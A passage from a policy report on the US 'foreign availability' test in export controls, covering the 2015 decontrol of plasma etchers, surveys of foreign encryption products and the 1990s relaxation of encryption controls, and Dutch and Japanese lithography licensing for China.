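- Size. A computer that fills a room is difficult to ship in secret, while a smuggler can put a small one in a suitcase.
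- The number installed. Officials can keep track of a few dozen machines at known addresses, but not of many thousands that owners resell.
- Dependence on the maker. If a machine stops working without the manufacturer's engineers and spare parts, the manufacturer can withdraw support from a buyer who breaks the rules.

Physics Today recounts a 1986 incident that shows how hard it was to control mid-sized computers. A West German vendor sent 40 American workstations to a Belgian distributor, who moved them to Vienna on their way to the Soviet bloc. US officials, apparently tipped off, broke up the scheme, but most of the equipment had already got through. Personal computers were far harder to track, with nearly 100 million in use worldwide by the end of 1988.

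A small product made only in the United States may be impossible to control, while a huge machine made in three countries may be easy to track. The four legal criteria for foreign availability leave out controllability, but policymakers still have to consider it. The 1991 National Academies panel included the "actual controllability" of goods in its conditions for effective controls, along with agreement among all the countries able to supply them. Lithography machines are much easier to control than AI accelerators because they are large, go to a small number of factories and need regular service. An accelerator fits in hand luggage, and data centres install thousands of them.

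A finding that a computer is too widely available to control does not end the political argument. Two years after the 1995 increase in the limit, two members of Congress, Floyd Spence and Ron Dellums, proposed tighter controls on computers. CCIA, which spoke for companies that would lose sales, called it "outrageous" to control technology that the government had already found to be widely available. Its argument did not settle the matter, because wide availability is a reason to drop controls only on computers of a given speed, and the two sides could still disagree about which speed that was. The defence authorisation law for 1998 made the President report new limits to Congress, and BIS was still following that procedure when it raised the limit again in 2016. *The Export Administration Act*, a 2010 overview by the Congressional Research Service, still lists the controllability of technology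 among the contentious themes of the export control debate.

### Plasma etchers: the claim and the evidence

After a lithography machine prints a pattern on a wafer, an etcher cuts that pattern into the material underneath. A plasma etcher turns gas into charged particles and drives them down at the wafer. The etching is anisotropic, meaning much faster downwards than sideways, so the walls of each trench are nearly vertical and the lines can be narrow and close together. A liquid chemical would also etch sideways under the mask.

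Entry 3B001.c required a US licence to export plasma etchers to China if they could produce features of 65 nanometres or less with no more than 10% variation across the wafer. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to control them too. American companies could still sell etchers to China with a licence. But in Semiconductor Digest's *SEMI wins request for etch equipment export control review* (2014), an executive of SEMI, the trade association of chip equipment and materials companies, said that applying took time and money and that customers might hold the uncertainty against the seller.

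SEMI submitted its claim on 16 July 2014, and on 8 September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened an assessment that SEMI called the first in more than 20 years. BIS's *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014) gave the public 15 days to send in evidence and asked for the names of Chinese models and makers, production and sales figures, any tests of Chinese etchers, and estimates of what the control cost American companies.

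BIS staff then met other agencies, heard from exporters and travelled to China, where they visited a company that made etchers meeting the 3B001.c limits and a foundry (a contract chipmaker) that used a Chinese etcher. The foundry visit was better evidence than a brochure or a sample because it showed a paying customer using the machine. On 9 February, BIS announced in the Federal Register (2015) that such etchers were available in fact to China from a Chinese source, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. The decision came within about five months of the opening notice, compared with an average of 16 months in the 1980s.

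Outsiders cannot check the finding because BIS published no production figures, model names or test results and did not name the company or the foundry. Its promise to protect trade secrets made it easier for companies to cooperate but kept these details from the public. Sufficient quantity is the hardest part to assess. The legal measure was military need, so BIS could find enough supply even if Chinese factories wanted many more etchers than Chinese companies could build.

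The American industry's reaction suggests that Chinese customers still wanted imported etchers. In Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015), an executive of Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, called the decision a big victory that would "help fuel growth". The company could expect little growth in China if local etchers already met all the demand. It may have hoped to take orders from Japanese competitors, but those customers would also have preferred imported machines.

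SEMI had help from AMEC, a Chinese etcher maker and SEMI member. American toolmakers gain from a finding that Chinese etchers are as good as their own. AMEC's interest is less obvious, because decontrol would make it easier for Americans to compete in its home market. That makes its evidence somewhat more credible, though official recognition that Chinese etchers matched American ones was also good advertising for AMEC.

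AMEC was also a customer for controlled American goods. It belonged to a programme under which approved Chinese companies could receive certain items without a separate licence for each shipment. In October 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2015) added another type of chipmaking equipment to AMEC's list. A company can count as a non-US source and still need American goods, though the listing does not prove that AMEC's etchers relied on American parts.

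### From the finding to decontrol

When BIS published its finding, SEMI's president welcomed "the decontrol of semiconductor etch equipment" prematurely, as the licence requirement was still in force. The requirement implemented a commitment shared with the other Wassenaar members, so BIS asked the State Department to propose that they drop the entry from their shared control list. SEMI wanted an exception to the licence requirement in the meantime.

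SEMI got a finding on 21 May 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) made the etchers eligible for a licence exception for civilian users. SEMI's claim was about finished machines, but the exception also covered software and technology for developing and producing them. A country that already has a good etcher on the market may still gain from American designs for a better one.

The Wassenaar members accepted the American proposal at their meeting in December 2015, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015) marks the entry for etchers as "deleted". The United States removed its own control on 20 September 2016, 26 months after SEMI's submission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016), which made the change, attributes the deletion to a foreign availability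 determination.

Deleting the entry went further than the published evidence required. The control covered every etcher from the 65-nanometre limit down to the most advanced, and BIS published no comparison between Chinese etchers and the best American ones. A Chinese machine that just met the limit would have been enough to decontrol them all. For lithography machines, the Wassenaar members instead relaxed the limit from 95 to 45 nanometres, which decontrolled older models but kept the newest under control. BIS put that change into effect in the same May 2015 rule that contained the exception for etchers.

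### Etching tools under control again

The October 2022 rule on American equipment for China's advanced chip factories covered etchers without giving them a special entry. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) added more kinds of tools to the control list itself. Dry etching equipment returned to its old paragraph, 3B001.c, with a new definition. The entry describes abilities that newer chip designs require, such as removing one material while leaving the one next to it almost untouched, instead of setting a single 65-nanometre limit.

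The new entry is consistent with the 2015 finding. BIS had compared Chinese and American etchers against a limit that was already several chip generations old. A machine that passed then might fall well short of the 2023 definition, or it might have improved enough to meet it. The 2018 Act did not require BIS to find out which was true before it imposed the new control. BIS still describes the claims procedure on its page *Foreign Availability Assessments*. A 2020 version of that page listed only one assessment, the one for plasma etchers.

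## Surveys that counted foreign encryption products

Unlike the makers of plasma etchers, encryption companies could not ask the Commerce Department for a finding of foreign availability. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption exports as munitions. Altman and McGlone point out in *Demystifying U.S. Encryption Export Controls* (1996) that the State Department's rules made no exception for software that buyers could easily get abroad. Companies that wanted looser controls took their case to Congress instead, using a count of foreign products as their main evidence.

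Much of the argument was about the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an encryption method that the US government published in 1977. DES uses a 56-bit key, so an eavesdropper may have to try up to 2^56 keys to read a message. American companies could generally export DES products only for financial uses or to subsidiaries of US firms. From 1992 they could get quick approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits, but each additional bit doubles the number of possible keys, so DES has 65,536 times as many keys as a 40-bit program. A machine that needed 176 years to try every DES key could try every 40-bit key in about a day.

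### The software industry's running count

In May 1993 the Software Publishers Association, a trade group for the personal computer software industry, commissioned a survey of encryption products. Trusted Information Systems (TIS), an American computer security company, worked on it. The first results came out on 2 June, and the company's president, Walker (1993), presented updated figures to a House subcommittee that October. TIS had a direct interest in the outcome because it had written an email encryption program that used DES and could not sell it even to the British Ministry of Defence.

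The survey team counted hardware, software and combinations of the two that encrypted text, files or data communications, but left out telephone and fax encryption. It gathered names from product literature, trade journals, association members and requests on the internet. At least two people read the literature on each product, and the team phoned sellers when technical details were unclear. By 12 October it had found 264 foreign products from 21 countries, including 86 from the United Kingdom and 33 from Germany. Of the foreign products, 123 used DES, and the team had confirmed that 58 foreign DES programs and programming kits were available. It also listed 288 American products, 142 of which used DES.

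Besides listing products, the team bought file encryption programs from companies in Israel, Britain, Denmark and Germany, and a Russian program through a British distributor. All of them reached the United States within days, and Walker called the DES programs "first rate". The purchases are good evidence that a buyer in a friendly country could get DES from abroad, but weaker evidence about buyers in countries that the United States regarded as adversaries, because the team reported no test orders placed from those countries. Walker supposed that the sellers' governments blocked exports only to destinations that CoCom restricted, but described this as conjecture.

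Officials were not persuaded. In July 1993 a government representative told a federal advisory board that the availability of foreign products was not enough and that someone had to assess their effect on the market. Walker replied that in similar cases the Commerce Department asked only whether foreign products existed, not what market share they had. He was right that market share is not one of the four criteria for foreign availability, but the criteria do include sufficient quantity and comparable quality. Proof that foreign products existed would therefore not have satisfied the Commerce Department either.

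Walker had only what he called anecdotal information about the effect on the market. He said one large computer company had lost two sales in Western Europe, together worth about $80 million, because it could not export the encryption in an integrated system. Another had lost a $60 million sale of network equipment. He did not name the companies, so outsiders could not check whether encryption was the deciding factor.

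### The government's own study

In late 1994 the President's National Security Advisor ordered an official study in response to the industry's claims, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*. The Commerce Department carried it out with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications. They finished it in July 1995 and released a censored version on 11 January 1996.

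The study assessed the market more than it catalogued products. Staff at 31 US embassies estimated local demand for encryption and the American share of sales. The NSA bought 28 foreign programs from 22 producers in 10 countries, using the TIS database among other sources, and had its codebreakers examine them. The Commerce Department also sent a questionnaire to 206 software companies and other interested parties, but only 36 makers of encryption software completed it. In *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy*, Commerce Under Secretary Reinsch (1996) called this "a disappointing response".

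*Commerce Report on Crypto Availability* (Banisar, 1996), an executive summary posted online, separates two markets that the TIS count had combined. American companies made about 75% of the general-purpose software on foreign markets, such as word processors and databases, and every general-purpose product with encryption that the Commerce Department found was American. In specialised security software, American companies faced competitors from countries such as Britain, Germany and Israel, though many of these competitors sold mainly in their home markets. A foreign buyer could therefore get a separate program for encrypting files, but not a foreign word processor with encryption built in.

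Sources in 14 countries told the embassies that US controls limited the American market share, and sources in seven said the controls had little or no effect. Only one company could give specific examples of a foreign competitor making a sale because the United States had refused a licence. Losses could still have been common, because only two of the companies that responded had ever been refused a licence. Many had never applied, and a company that never bid for a contract had no refusal to report. Small security firms sold only at home, while larger ones exported versions with weaker encryption.

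The NSA found that some of the foreign programs were less secure than their makers advertised, but the government blacked out the analysis of the products. According to the study, customers could not measure the strength of encryption, so they sometimes chose a foreign product with a DES label over an American one that looked weaker. The American company then loses the sale to a product that is not really comparable. The control may still serve its purpose, because the buyer ends up with encryption that the NSA can break more easily than the label suggests.

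### The George Washington University survey of 1999

TIS kept adding to its database until December 1997, when it contained 656 foreign products from 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues), published on 10 June 1999, updated the foreign entries. The new survey was not an independent check on the earlier one, because Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University, had worked on the TIS count from the start, and the university's partner in 1999 was the former research division of TIS. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned for looser controls, partly funded the 1999 survey.

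The researchers posted requests for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, but they found most of the new products with web search engines. They counted programs, programming kits, chips, circuit boards, smart cards and telephones as products, whether the maker sold them or gave them away. The form they circulated asked for each product's algorithm (the mathematical procedure it used for encryption) and key length. Reporting the number of units sold was optional, and the report contains no total for sales.

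The new count was 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. The United Kingdom led with 139 and Germany followed with 104, ahead of Canada, Australia, Switzerland, Sweden, the Netherlands and Israel. The researchers also listed 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

The researchers had found the 149 additional products in three weeks and expected to find many more with more time, so 805 was a minimum. The rise from 264 in 1993 is a poor measure of how fast foreign supply grew, because some of the increase came from longer searching. Some also probably came from a wider definition, since the database now had categories for voice and fax encryption.

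By 1999 the foreign products that mattered were those with algorithms stronger than DES. A custom-built machine had found a DES key in 56 hours in July 1998, and that autumn the remaining US restrictions applied mainly to keys longer than 56 bits. Hoffman and colleagues identified at least 167 products with stronger algorithms, about a fifth of the 805. Of these, 123 offered Triple DES, which applies DES three times; 54 offered the Swiss algorithm IDEA; and 36 offered Blowfish, an American design. Some offered more than one.

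The report's best evidence of lost American business is the German company Brokat, founded in 1994. The example comes from the 1998 findings of an official advisory panel, the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption, which the researchers reprinted. Brokat entered internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in 10% or less of its revenue, so the export control may have cost American companies far more in banking software sales than in encryption sales. But the panel did not name a contract that an American company had lost to Brokat, and the size of the loss is unknown.

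Hoffman and colleagues also collected advertisements in which foreign companies used the American controls as a selling point. Cybernetica of Estonia promised "long keys and no backdoors", and JCP of Britain described American export versions as "crippled". The advertisements show that these companies expected the controls to help them, but they don't show how many customers the companies won. The advisory panel warned that "simply counting" foreign products did not accurately measure the controls' impact, and the researchers left the economic effects to future work.

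### The 2016 survey

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* for a different debate. Officials in the United States and Britain were discussing laws that would require backdoors, built-in ways for the authorities to read encrypted data. Schneier and his coauthors argued that criminals would avoid such a law by switching to foreign products.

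Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, asked the readers of his blog and newsletter for product names and later published a draft for them to correct. This produced about 600 entries. The researchers found the rest in Wikipedia's comparison lists, app stores and GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They took most of their information from the products' own websites. They counted any generally available hardware or software that incorporated encryption, including password managers and private networking services.

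The survey found 865 encryption products from 55 countries. Of these, 304 were American and 546 were foreign, and the researchers could not assign a country to the other 15. Germany had 112, followed by the United Kingdom (54), Canada (47), France (41) and Sweden (33). Of the 587 suppliers, 374 were outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source, so anyone could read and copy their code.

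The fall from 805 foreign products to 546 does not mean foreign supply shrank. Both figures are minimums, and very few of the products from 1999 were still on the later list. Schneier and colleagues wrote that they were adding entries until the last minute and could easily have continued.

Assigning products to countries had also become harder. When Schneier announced the results in *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey* (2016), a member of the OpenSSL project objected that the list described its widely used encryption software as Australian. Only one of the project's 15 active developers lived in Australia; three lived in the United States and most of the others in Europe. Such errors matter little to the survey's argument, because a government would struggle to force a backdoor on a team spread over so many countries.

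The survey supports the claim that a determined user has alternatives. It also says that switching is easy, but it does not examine whether people switch. It notes that American products were the most widely used, and predicts that a backdoor law would mainly affect people who do not care enough about surveillance to change products.

### The counts and the four legal criteria

The surveys could probably have met the available-in-fact criterion for friendly countries, since Part 768, the regulation on foreign availability, accepts advertisements and sales receipts as evidence. Meeting it for controlled countries would have been harder, because the official study found that all the major producing countries restricted encryption exports to some extent. Free software on the internet avoided those restrictions, but according to Walker the government did not count it as a commercial product.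 A controlled country's own products would also count. The 1999 list includes Russia but not mainland China, perhaps because the researchers relied heavily on English-language sources.

A foreign address does not prove that a supplier is independent of American companies. When TIS could not export its email program, its British subsidiary hired scientists to write a new version from the same public specifications. A survey could count that version as British. Many of the foreign products also used American algorithms, especially DES, but this gave the United States no control over their makers, because the algorithms were public and anyone could use them without an American supplier.

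**Sufficient quantity.** None of the surveys published sales or production totals for the products it listed. This hardly matters for software, since one good program can serve every user. But hardware still dominated the foreign market in 1993, and a database entry does not show how many encryption devices a company could deliver.

Comparable quality was the most disputed criterion. The Commerce Department wrote in its March 1998 annual report that "on the whole, American encryption is superior". In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe (1998) answered that this claim was hard to rebut while the evidence remained secret. He also argued that the necessary mathematics was open to anyone and that the IDEA cipher had stood up to public scrutiny. Hoffman and colleagues wrote that their partner had bought or downloaded many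 foreign products over the years, and that these were, on average, comparable in quality to American ones. Schneier and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2016, but based it on marketing material.

Wolfe's reply is more convincing about algorithms than about finished programs. A program can use IDEA and still expose its keys through a programming mistake that a catalogue would not reveal. Finding such mistakes requires tests like the NSA's, and Hoffman and colleagues published no test results. The NSA was better equipped to judge, but it examined only 28 programs, and outsiders learned only that some were weaker than advertised. The agency also had a reason to keep the details secret, since users would presumably have abandoned any program they knew it could break.

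Buyers had a substitute if even one foreign program for each purpose was sound and they could identify it, however poor the others were. Both sides were therefore using the wrong measure for software when they argued about average quality. The official finding that some products were weak does not rule out such a substitute.

A sound foreign program could still be a poor substitute if it did not work with the software people already used. Wolfe said that more than 80% of the software used overseas was American, but argued that foreign encryption worked well with it. His best example is Netscape, which published the source code of its browser on 31 March 1998 without the encryption, to comply with the controls. A group of Australian and British programmers had a version with strong encryption ready 15 hours later. Brokat and its competitor Baltimore Technologies sold products that strengthened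 the encryption of American browsers.

The programmers could repair Netscape's browser because its code was public. Microsoft's code was not public, and the export version of Excel had 40-bit encryption. A foreign user could still protect an Excel file with a separate program, but had to know that the built-in encryption was weak, find a better product and use it every time. The controls could therefore leave many ordinary users with weak encryption while doing little to stop a government or a careful criminal. None of the surveys measured how many foreign users protected their files with a separate program.

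## What the policy record shows about why encryption controls were relaxed

The surveys of foreign products persuaded many members of Congress but never led to an official finding of foreign availability. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list, where the legal test for foreign availability would normally have applied, but the same order exempted encryption from the test. The government then relaxed the controls in steps, and by the end of 2000 American companies could sell strong encryption to most private buyers in the world. Foreign supply was one of several pressures to relax the controls, and officials seldom cited it as their reason.

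### The exemption of November 1996

The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the law required officials to consider foreign availability for goods on the Commerce Department's list, but not for munitions. Moving encryption to that list would therefore have let software companies use the procedure that had freed personal computers from export controls in 1989.

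In *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Executive Order 13026), Clinton (1996) stopped the foreign availability provisions of the 1979 Act from applying to encryption. He did so because he determined that encryption exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign sources, and that nobody could examine the facts about foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. The Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products in a particular case but did not have to issue a licence or lift a control because of them.

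Clinton protected the exemption further in an accompanying memorandum, the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996). If Congress passed a new export control law, three departments would re-examine whether encryption could be adequately controlled under it. If not, encryption would return to the munitions list where the law allowed. A law that merely revived the mandatory test might therefore have sent encryption back to the State Department, which had no such test. Clinton attributed the move to Commerce to the growing civilian use of encryption and the value of the market to the US economy, and did not list foreign competitors among his reasons.

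### The case for controlling what others also sell

According to the National Research Council, the controls had two main purposes: to delay the spread of strong encryption, and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products. The controls could serve both purposes even if foreign buyers had alternatives. Intelligence agencies select messages of interest from huge volumes of unencrypted messages. If senders encrypt one message in a hundred, analysts can read the other 99. Analysts would lose most of those 99 if popular email programs began to encrypt everything automatically, even though any of the senders could have bought a good foreign program years earlier.

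This argument was stronger because more than half of world sales in information technology came from the United States. By restricting American software companies, the government could influence what most foreign users had on their computers.

Officials made the same case to Congress. Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick testified in September 1996 that most people and businesses with a serious need for strong encryption would not rely on programs downloaded from the internet. Her testimony appears in *Protection of National Security and Public Safety Act* (1999), the House Armed Services Committee's report on a later encryption bill. In July 1999 Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told the committee that the foreign availability argument was "seductive, but flawed". He said that strong encryption was not available everywhere abroad and that the United States would gain nothing by speeding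 its spread to people who wished the country harm.

This argument is strong for ordinary users but weaker for the people intelligence agencies most want to watch. The National Research Council pointed out that major powers tended to use their own ciphers, and that some foreign targets already had encryption that was unbreakable in practice. Hamre testified that Osama bin Laden was using encrypted technology. He meant this as a warning against decontrol, but it also implied that the existing controls had failed to keep encryption from bin Laden.

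It was also hard to tell how much the controls had slowed ordinary users' adoption of encryption. Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the traffic intercepted abroad was unencrypted. But few Americans used encryption either, even though they could legally buy any product they liked, which suggests that lack of interest explained part of the low use abroad. The controls may have affected Americans too, because American companies made about half their sales to foreign customers and often sold a single, weaker version everywhere to avoid the cost of two. The Council thought the controls and the lack of interest were probably both responsible for the low use.

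Clinton's argument about secrecy was only partly convincing. The National Research Council reported that 13 of its 16 committee members had security clearances, and that those 13 concluded the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified facts. A formal finding on a named foreign program is harder to make public, because publishing the program's weaknesses would warn its users.

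### How critics used the surveys

The National Research Council's committee used the TIS count, which had reached 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones, by March 1996. Its members read brochures and manuals for some foreign products and found basic mistakes. One British program accepted a single-character key. An Israeli product came with a "super-password" supplied by its maker. TIS had brochures for all the products but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves, so the Council expected closer testing to reveal more defects. The Council had no reason to think comparable American security products were better on average.

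The National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and making products with 56-bit DES easy to export. It based this more on the foreign products that might appear than on those already for sale. As demand for security grew, the committee argued, customers might stop accepting weak encryption to get American software that was otherwise better, and foreign companies would fill the gap. This would also hurt intelligence agencies, which had known DES for 20 years and would find it harder to follow the state of commercial encryption if its main suppliers were foreign. The committee also cautioned that ending the controls would not by itself guarantee American companies a market abroad.

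In Congress, the argument became part of the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bills. The 1997 House bill would have ended the licence requirement for generally available encryption software. According to CCIA's *'SAFE' Encryption Bill Wins Approval of House International Relations Committee* (1997), the committee approved the bill unanimously in July, and the trade association's lawyer praised it for acknowledging that strong encryption was already widely available at home and abroad. A version of the bill in *House Report 105-108* uses the term "foreign availability" as defined in the export regulations.

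The House International Relations Committee's *Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999) contains a fuller version. It offered exporters two main routes, both after a single technical review of up to 30 working days:

- A product that was generally available, for example in shops or on the internet, would need no licence.
- For other products with a civilian use, the Secretary of Commerce would have to approve the export if a foreign supplier sold something of comparable security "without effective restrictions". Approval would also be compulsory for a country where foreign-owned banks could already receive products of comparable strength.

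The second route was a simpler foreign availability test than the one in the 1979 Act. It had no quantity criterion, which makes sense for software, and it did not let the President override a positive finding. The Secretary could still block sales to particular buyers on credible evidence of military, terrorist or certain criminal uses. But mass-market software would have gone through the first route, under which an American program on sale in American shops would have qualified even if no foreign company made anything like it.

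The House International Relations Committee cited the George Washington University survey as evidence, but wrote that the survey had found over 800 "strong" encryption products abroad. The researchers had identified strong algorithms in only about a fifth of those products. The House Armed Services Committee reported that figure correctly and used it against the bill. The International Relations Committee also cited an estimate that export controls could cost the computer industry $30 billion to $60 billion a year by 2000. The estimate came from the heads of 13 American technology companies, which had an obvious interest in the outcome.

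The International Relations Committee approved its version of the bill by 33 votes to 5 on 13 July 1999. Eight days later the Armed Services Committee voted 47 to 6 to replace the whole text. The new text let the President set the strength of encryption that companies could export without a licence, and assigned the question of foreign availability to an advisory board whose recommendations would not bind him. It also required a survey of foreign products' market shares every six months, the kind of evidence officials had asked for in 1993.

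The House Intelligence Committee's *Encryption for the National Interest Act* (1999) also provided for a board. The act defined foreign availability by reference to the export regulations, though these had exempted encryption from mandatory review since the end of 1996.

Five committees had approved versions of the bill by August 1999, and Gregson reported in *Encryption Bill Headed to Full House* that the full House might vote in September. On 16 September the administration announced its largest relaxation of encryption controls yet. Congress never enacted any version of the bill.

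### The relaxations and the official reasons

The House Judiciary Committee's *Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999) and the Armed Services report describe the changes up to 1998. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) from the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) describes the later ones.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 1996 (announced) | Companies can export 56-bit products under renewable six-month licences if they commit to building key recovery into future products |
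| June 1997 | Netscape and Microsoft can export 128-bit products for banking and financial transactions |
| September 1998 (announced) | 56-bit products are free after one review; banks, insurers, health organisations and online merchants in more than 40 countries can receive stronger ones without a licence; the government stops insisting on key recovery |
| January 2000 | Non-government buyers outside embargoed countries can receive products of any strength after a technical review; government buyers can also receive "retail" products |
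| October 2000 | Any buyer in the European Union and eight other countries can receive nearly all encryption products as soon as the exporter notifies the government |

Key recovery lets someone other than the user, such as an outside company or an office in the user's own organisation, recover the key. Police with legal authority could then read the data. When Vice President Gore announced the bargain in 1996, he said it would support electronic commerce and keep American companies competitive. In a paper quoted by the Armed Services Committee, the administration admitted that the change carried national security risks, which the government would accept for a limited time to get key recovery established.

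Officials justified the January 2000 rules as a way to keep American companies competitive while balancing security, commerce and privacy. They also said the rules responded to "international marketplace developments", a fairly direct reference to foreign competition. But the Bureau of Export Administration placed that statement next to the full text of Clinton's exemption and made no finding about any foreign product.

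In the same report, the bureau argued that encryption controls "can be very effective" because most of the growth in foreign production was in countries that shared American security concerns, and because a "core group" of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. It did not say that these companies were American, though the market figures from 1996 suggest that many were.

The claim is weaker evidence than it looks. The 1979 Act required the Secretary to assess the controls' effectiveness, so the department had to make some such claim to keep them. The controls had also become far less ambitious. In fiscal year 2000 the department approved 842 applications worth about $1.9 billion, denied nine worth about $3 million, and returned 243 without a decision. Such a system can inform the government about new products and keep some of them from hostile states or foreign armed forces, but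 it can't do much to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign users, which was the strongest argument for the controls in 1996.

### Rival explanations

The failure of key recovery best explains the timing of the 1998 relaxation. Gore's bargain let companies export 56-bit products without key recovery for only two years. By September 1998 the administration had to enforce that deadline, extend it or drop the key recovery requirement. Enforcing it would have banned products that companies were already selling abroad.

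Key recovery was in trouble partly because foreign customers who did not want a third party to have access to their keys could buy from companies in countries that did not require such access. The House International Relations Committee argued that the policy depended on other governments adopting the same rule, and that European governments had shown they would not. But key recovery would have had problems even without foreign competition. Eleven leading cryptographers warned in 1997 that it would create new security weaknesses and could cost many billions of dollars. The Armed Services Committee observed that companies appeared to be complying with the key recovery requirements, but this showed only that they were willing to submit plans, not that they had found customers.

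Internet commerce fits the details of the early changes better than foreign availability does. Officials relaxed controls first for banks, then for insurers, hospitals and online shops. These buyers needed to protect payments and personal records, and governments could usually identify them and ask them for information. If officials had been responding to foreign products, they would probably have freed the kinds of product that foreign companies already sold, whoever the buyer was.

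Free publication of source code weakens an export control even where there is no foreign producer, because anyone can copy a published program, whether its author is American or foreign. In 2000 BMC Engineering told the Commerce Department that controls on internet sales were unenforceable because the seller could not verify who the buyer was. The Bureau of Export Administration admitted that open-source encryption was harder to control than proprietary products. These difficulties may help explain why the January 2000 rules were so lenient on retail software.

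The court cases also concerned publication. Officials let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook containing encryption programs but required a licence for the same programs on a diskette. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal court in Washington refused to review the decision to treat the diskette as a munition. Daniel Bernstein sued because he wanted to publish his own encryption program. A court in California ruled that the licence requirement violated his freedom of speech. An appeals court upheld that decision in 1999 but later withdrew its own ruling so that it could rehear the case.

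These rulings may have influenced the treatment of source code. In 1996 Clinton classified posting it on the internet as an export unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign access. By 2004, people could post it if they notified the government, according to the Department of Commerce's *2005 Foreign Policy Controls* (2005). But a decision about one author's right to publish did not require the government to let companies sell finished products to foreign insurers or hospitals. The 1998 relaxation also came before the appeals court ruled.

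European liberalisation has the clearest official support as a cause. The Bureau of Export Administration wrote that the October 2000 rules were meant to coordinate American policy with new European Union regulations. The Department of Commerce later said the aim was to keep the EU's "license-free zone" from putting American companies at a disadvantage. This is in substance the foreign availability argument, since European buyers could get encryption from European companies with less delay. But European liberalisation explains a fairly small step. The January rules had already opened most of the European market, and the October rules mainly ended a 30-day wait and added government buyers and more sophisticated products.

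The United States had first tried to deal with foreign supply through negotiation. Until December 1998, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement could let their companies export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. American officials regarded this as a loophole, and the members agreed to a limit of 64 bits. In January 2000 the United States allowed its own companies to export retail encryption products of any strength after a review, and the Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit that December.

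### How far the argument moved Congress and the White House

Foreign availability was never a legally binding test for encryption controls. The State Department did not have to apply it before the end of 1996, nor did the Commerce Department afterwards, and the bills that would have made it compulsory for encryption failed.

The argument divided Congress. It helped win large majorities in the committee responsible for export controls, but the committees responsible for defence and intelligence made foreign availability only a subject for advice. It is uncertain how the full House would have voted. But the administration announced its broadest relaxation in the month when a vote was possible, and the prospect of losing control of the policy probably affected the timing. The unanimous committee vote of 1997 had brought no comparable concession for more than a year, so pressure from Congress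 is unlikely to have been enough on its own.

The White House appears to have responded more to the danger of future competitors than to the number of existing foreign products. Officials disputed the surveys of those products throughout but repeatedly said they wanted American companies to keep their lead. Even the House Intelligence Committee, which wanted to keep the controls, proposed a finding that American dominance of the world encryption market was "essential to the national security interests of the United States". Someone who believed that could support relaxing the controls without accepting that foreign encryption was already as good as American encryption. The official position on the foreign availability test did not change, and as late as 2005 the Department of Commerce wrote that the government's "foreign policy concerns override the impact of foreign availability".

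## Lithography and other chipmaking tools: makers, shipments and performance

Officials who defended the encryption controls could point to American companies' dominance of the world software market, but the United States has no such position in lithography. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly in EUV machines. It also had 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines in 2024, and Japan's Nikon had the other 1.3%, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Every advanced lithography machine therefore has a non-US source, and whether China can buy one depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments and on how hard the United States is willing to press them.

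No American company sells immersion DUV or EUV machines, so none can make the usual complaint behind a foreign availability claim, that it is losing sales to a foreign competitor. The American companies that could lose sales make other tools. Applied Materials and Lam Research sell deposition and etching machines, in competition with Tokyo Electron of Japan and Chinese firms such as Naura and AMEC. KLA sells machines that inspect and measure wafers.

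### Dutch and Japanese licences

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to ship its advanced machines to China. The United States pushed the Netherlands to block the sale of an EUV machine in 2019, and export controls have kept EUV machines out of China since then. The Dutch rules sort immersion DUV machines by overlay, the error in lining up one exposure with another. Since September 2023 ASML has needed a licence for machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, which covers the NXT:2000i and later models. A year later the Netherlands added the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

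A licence requirement still allows some sales. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to the AI Futures Project, and approved Chinese factories can still get a version of the older NXT:1980Di. That machine can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning, so the control on it works only if the factory uses it as it told licensing officials it would. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, Senator Pete Ricketts describes such controls as a patchwork "that Beijing easily bypasses using front companies".

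For factories that can get a licence, the NXT:1980Di would meet all four criteria for foreign availability, even though the Netherlands is an ally, because the buyer is in a controlled country. ASML therefore does more than any other foreign supplier to weaken the controls on immersion DUV, and Chinese toolmakers matter much less for now.

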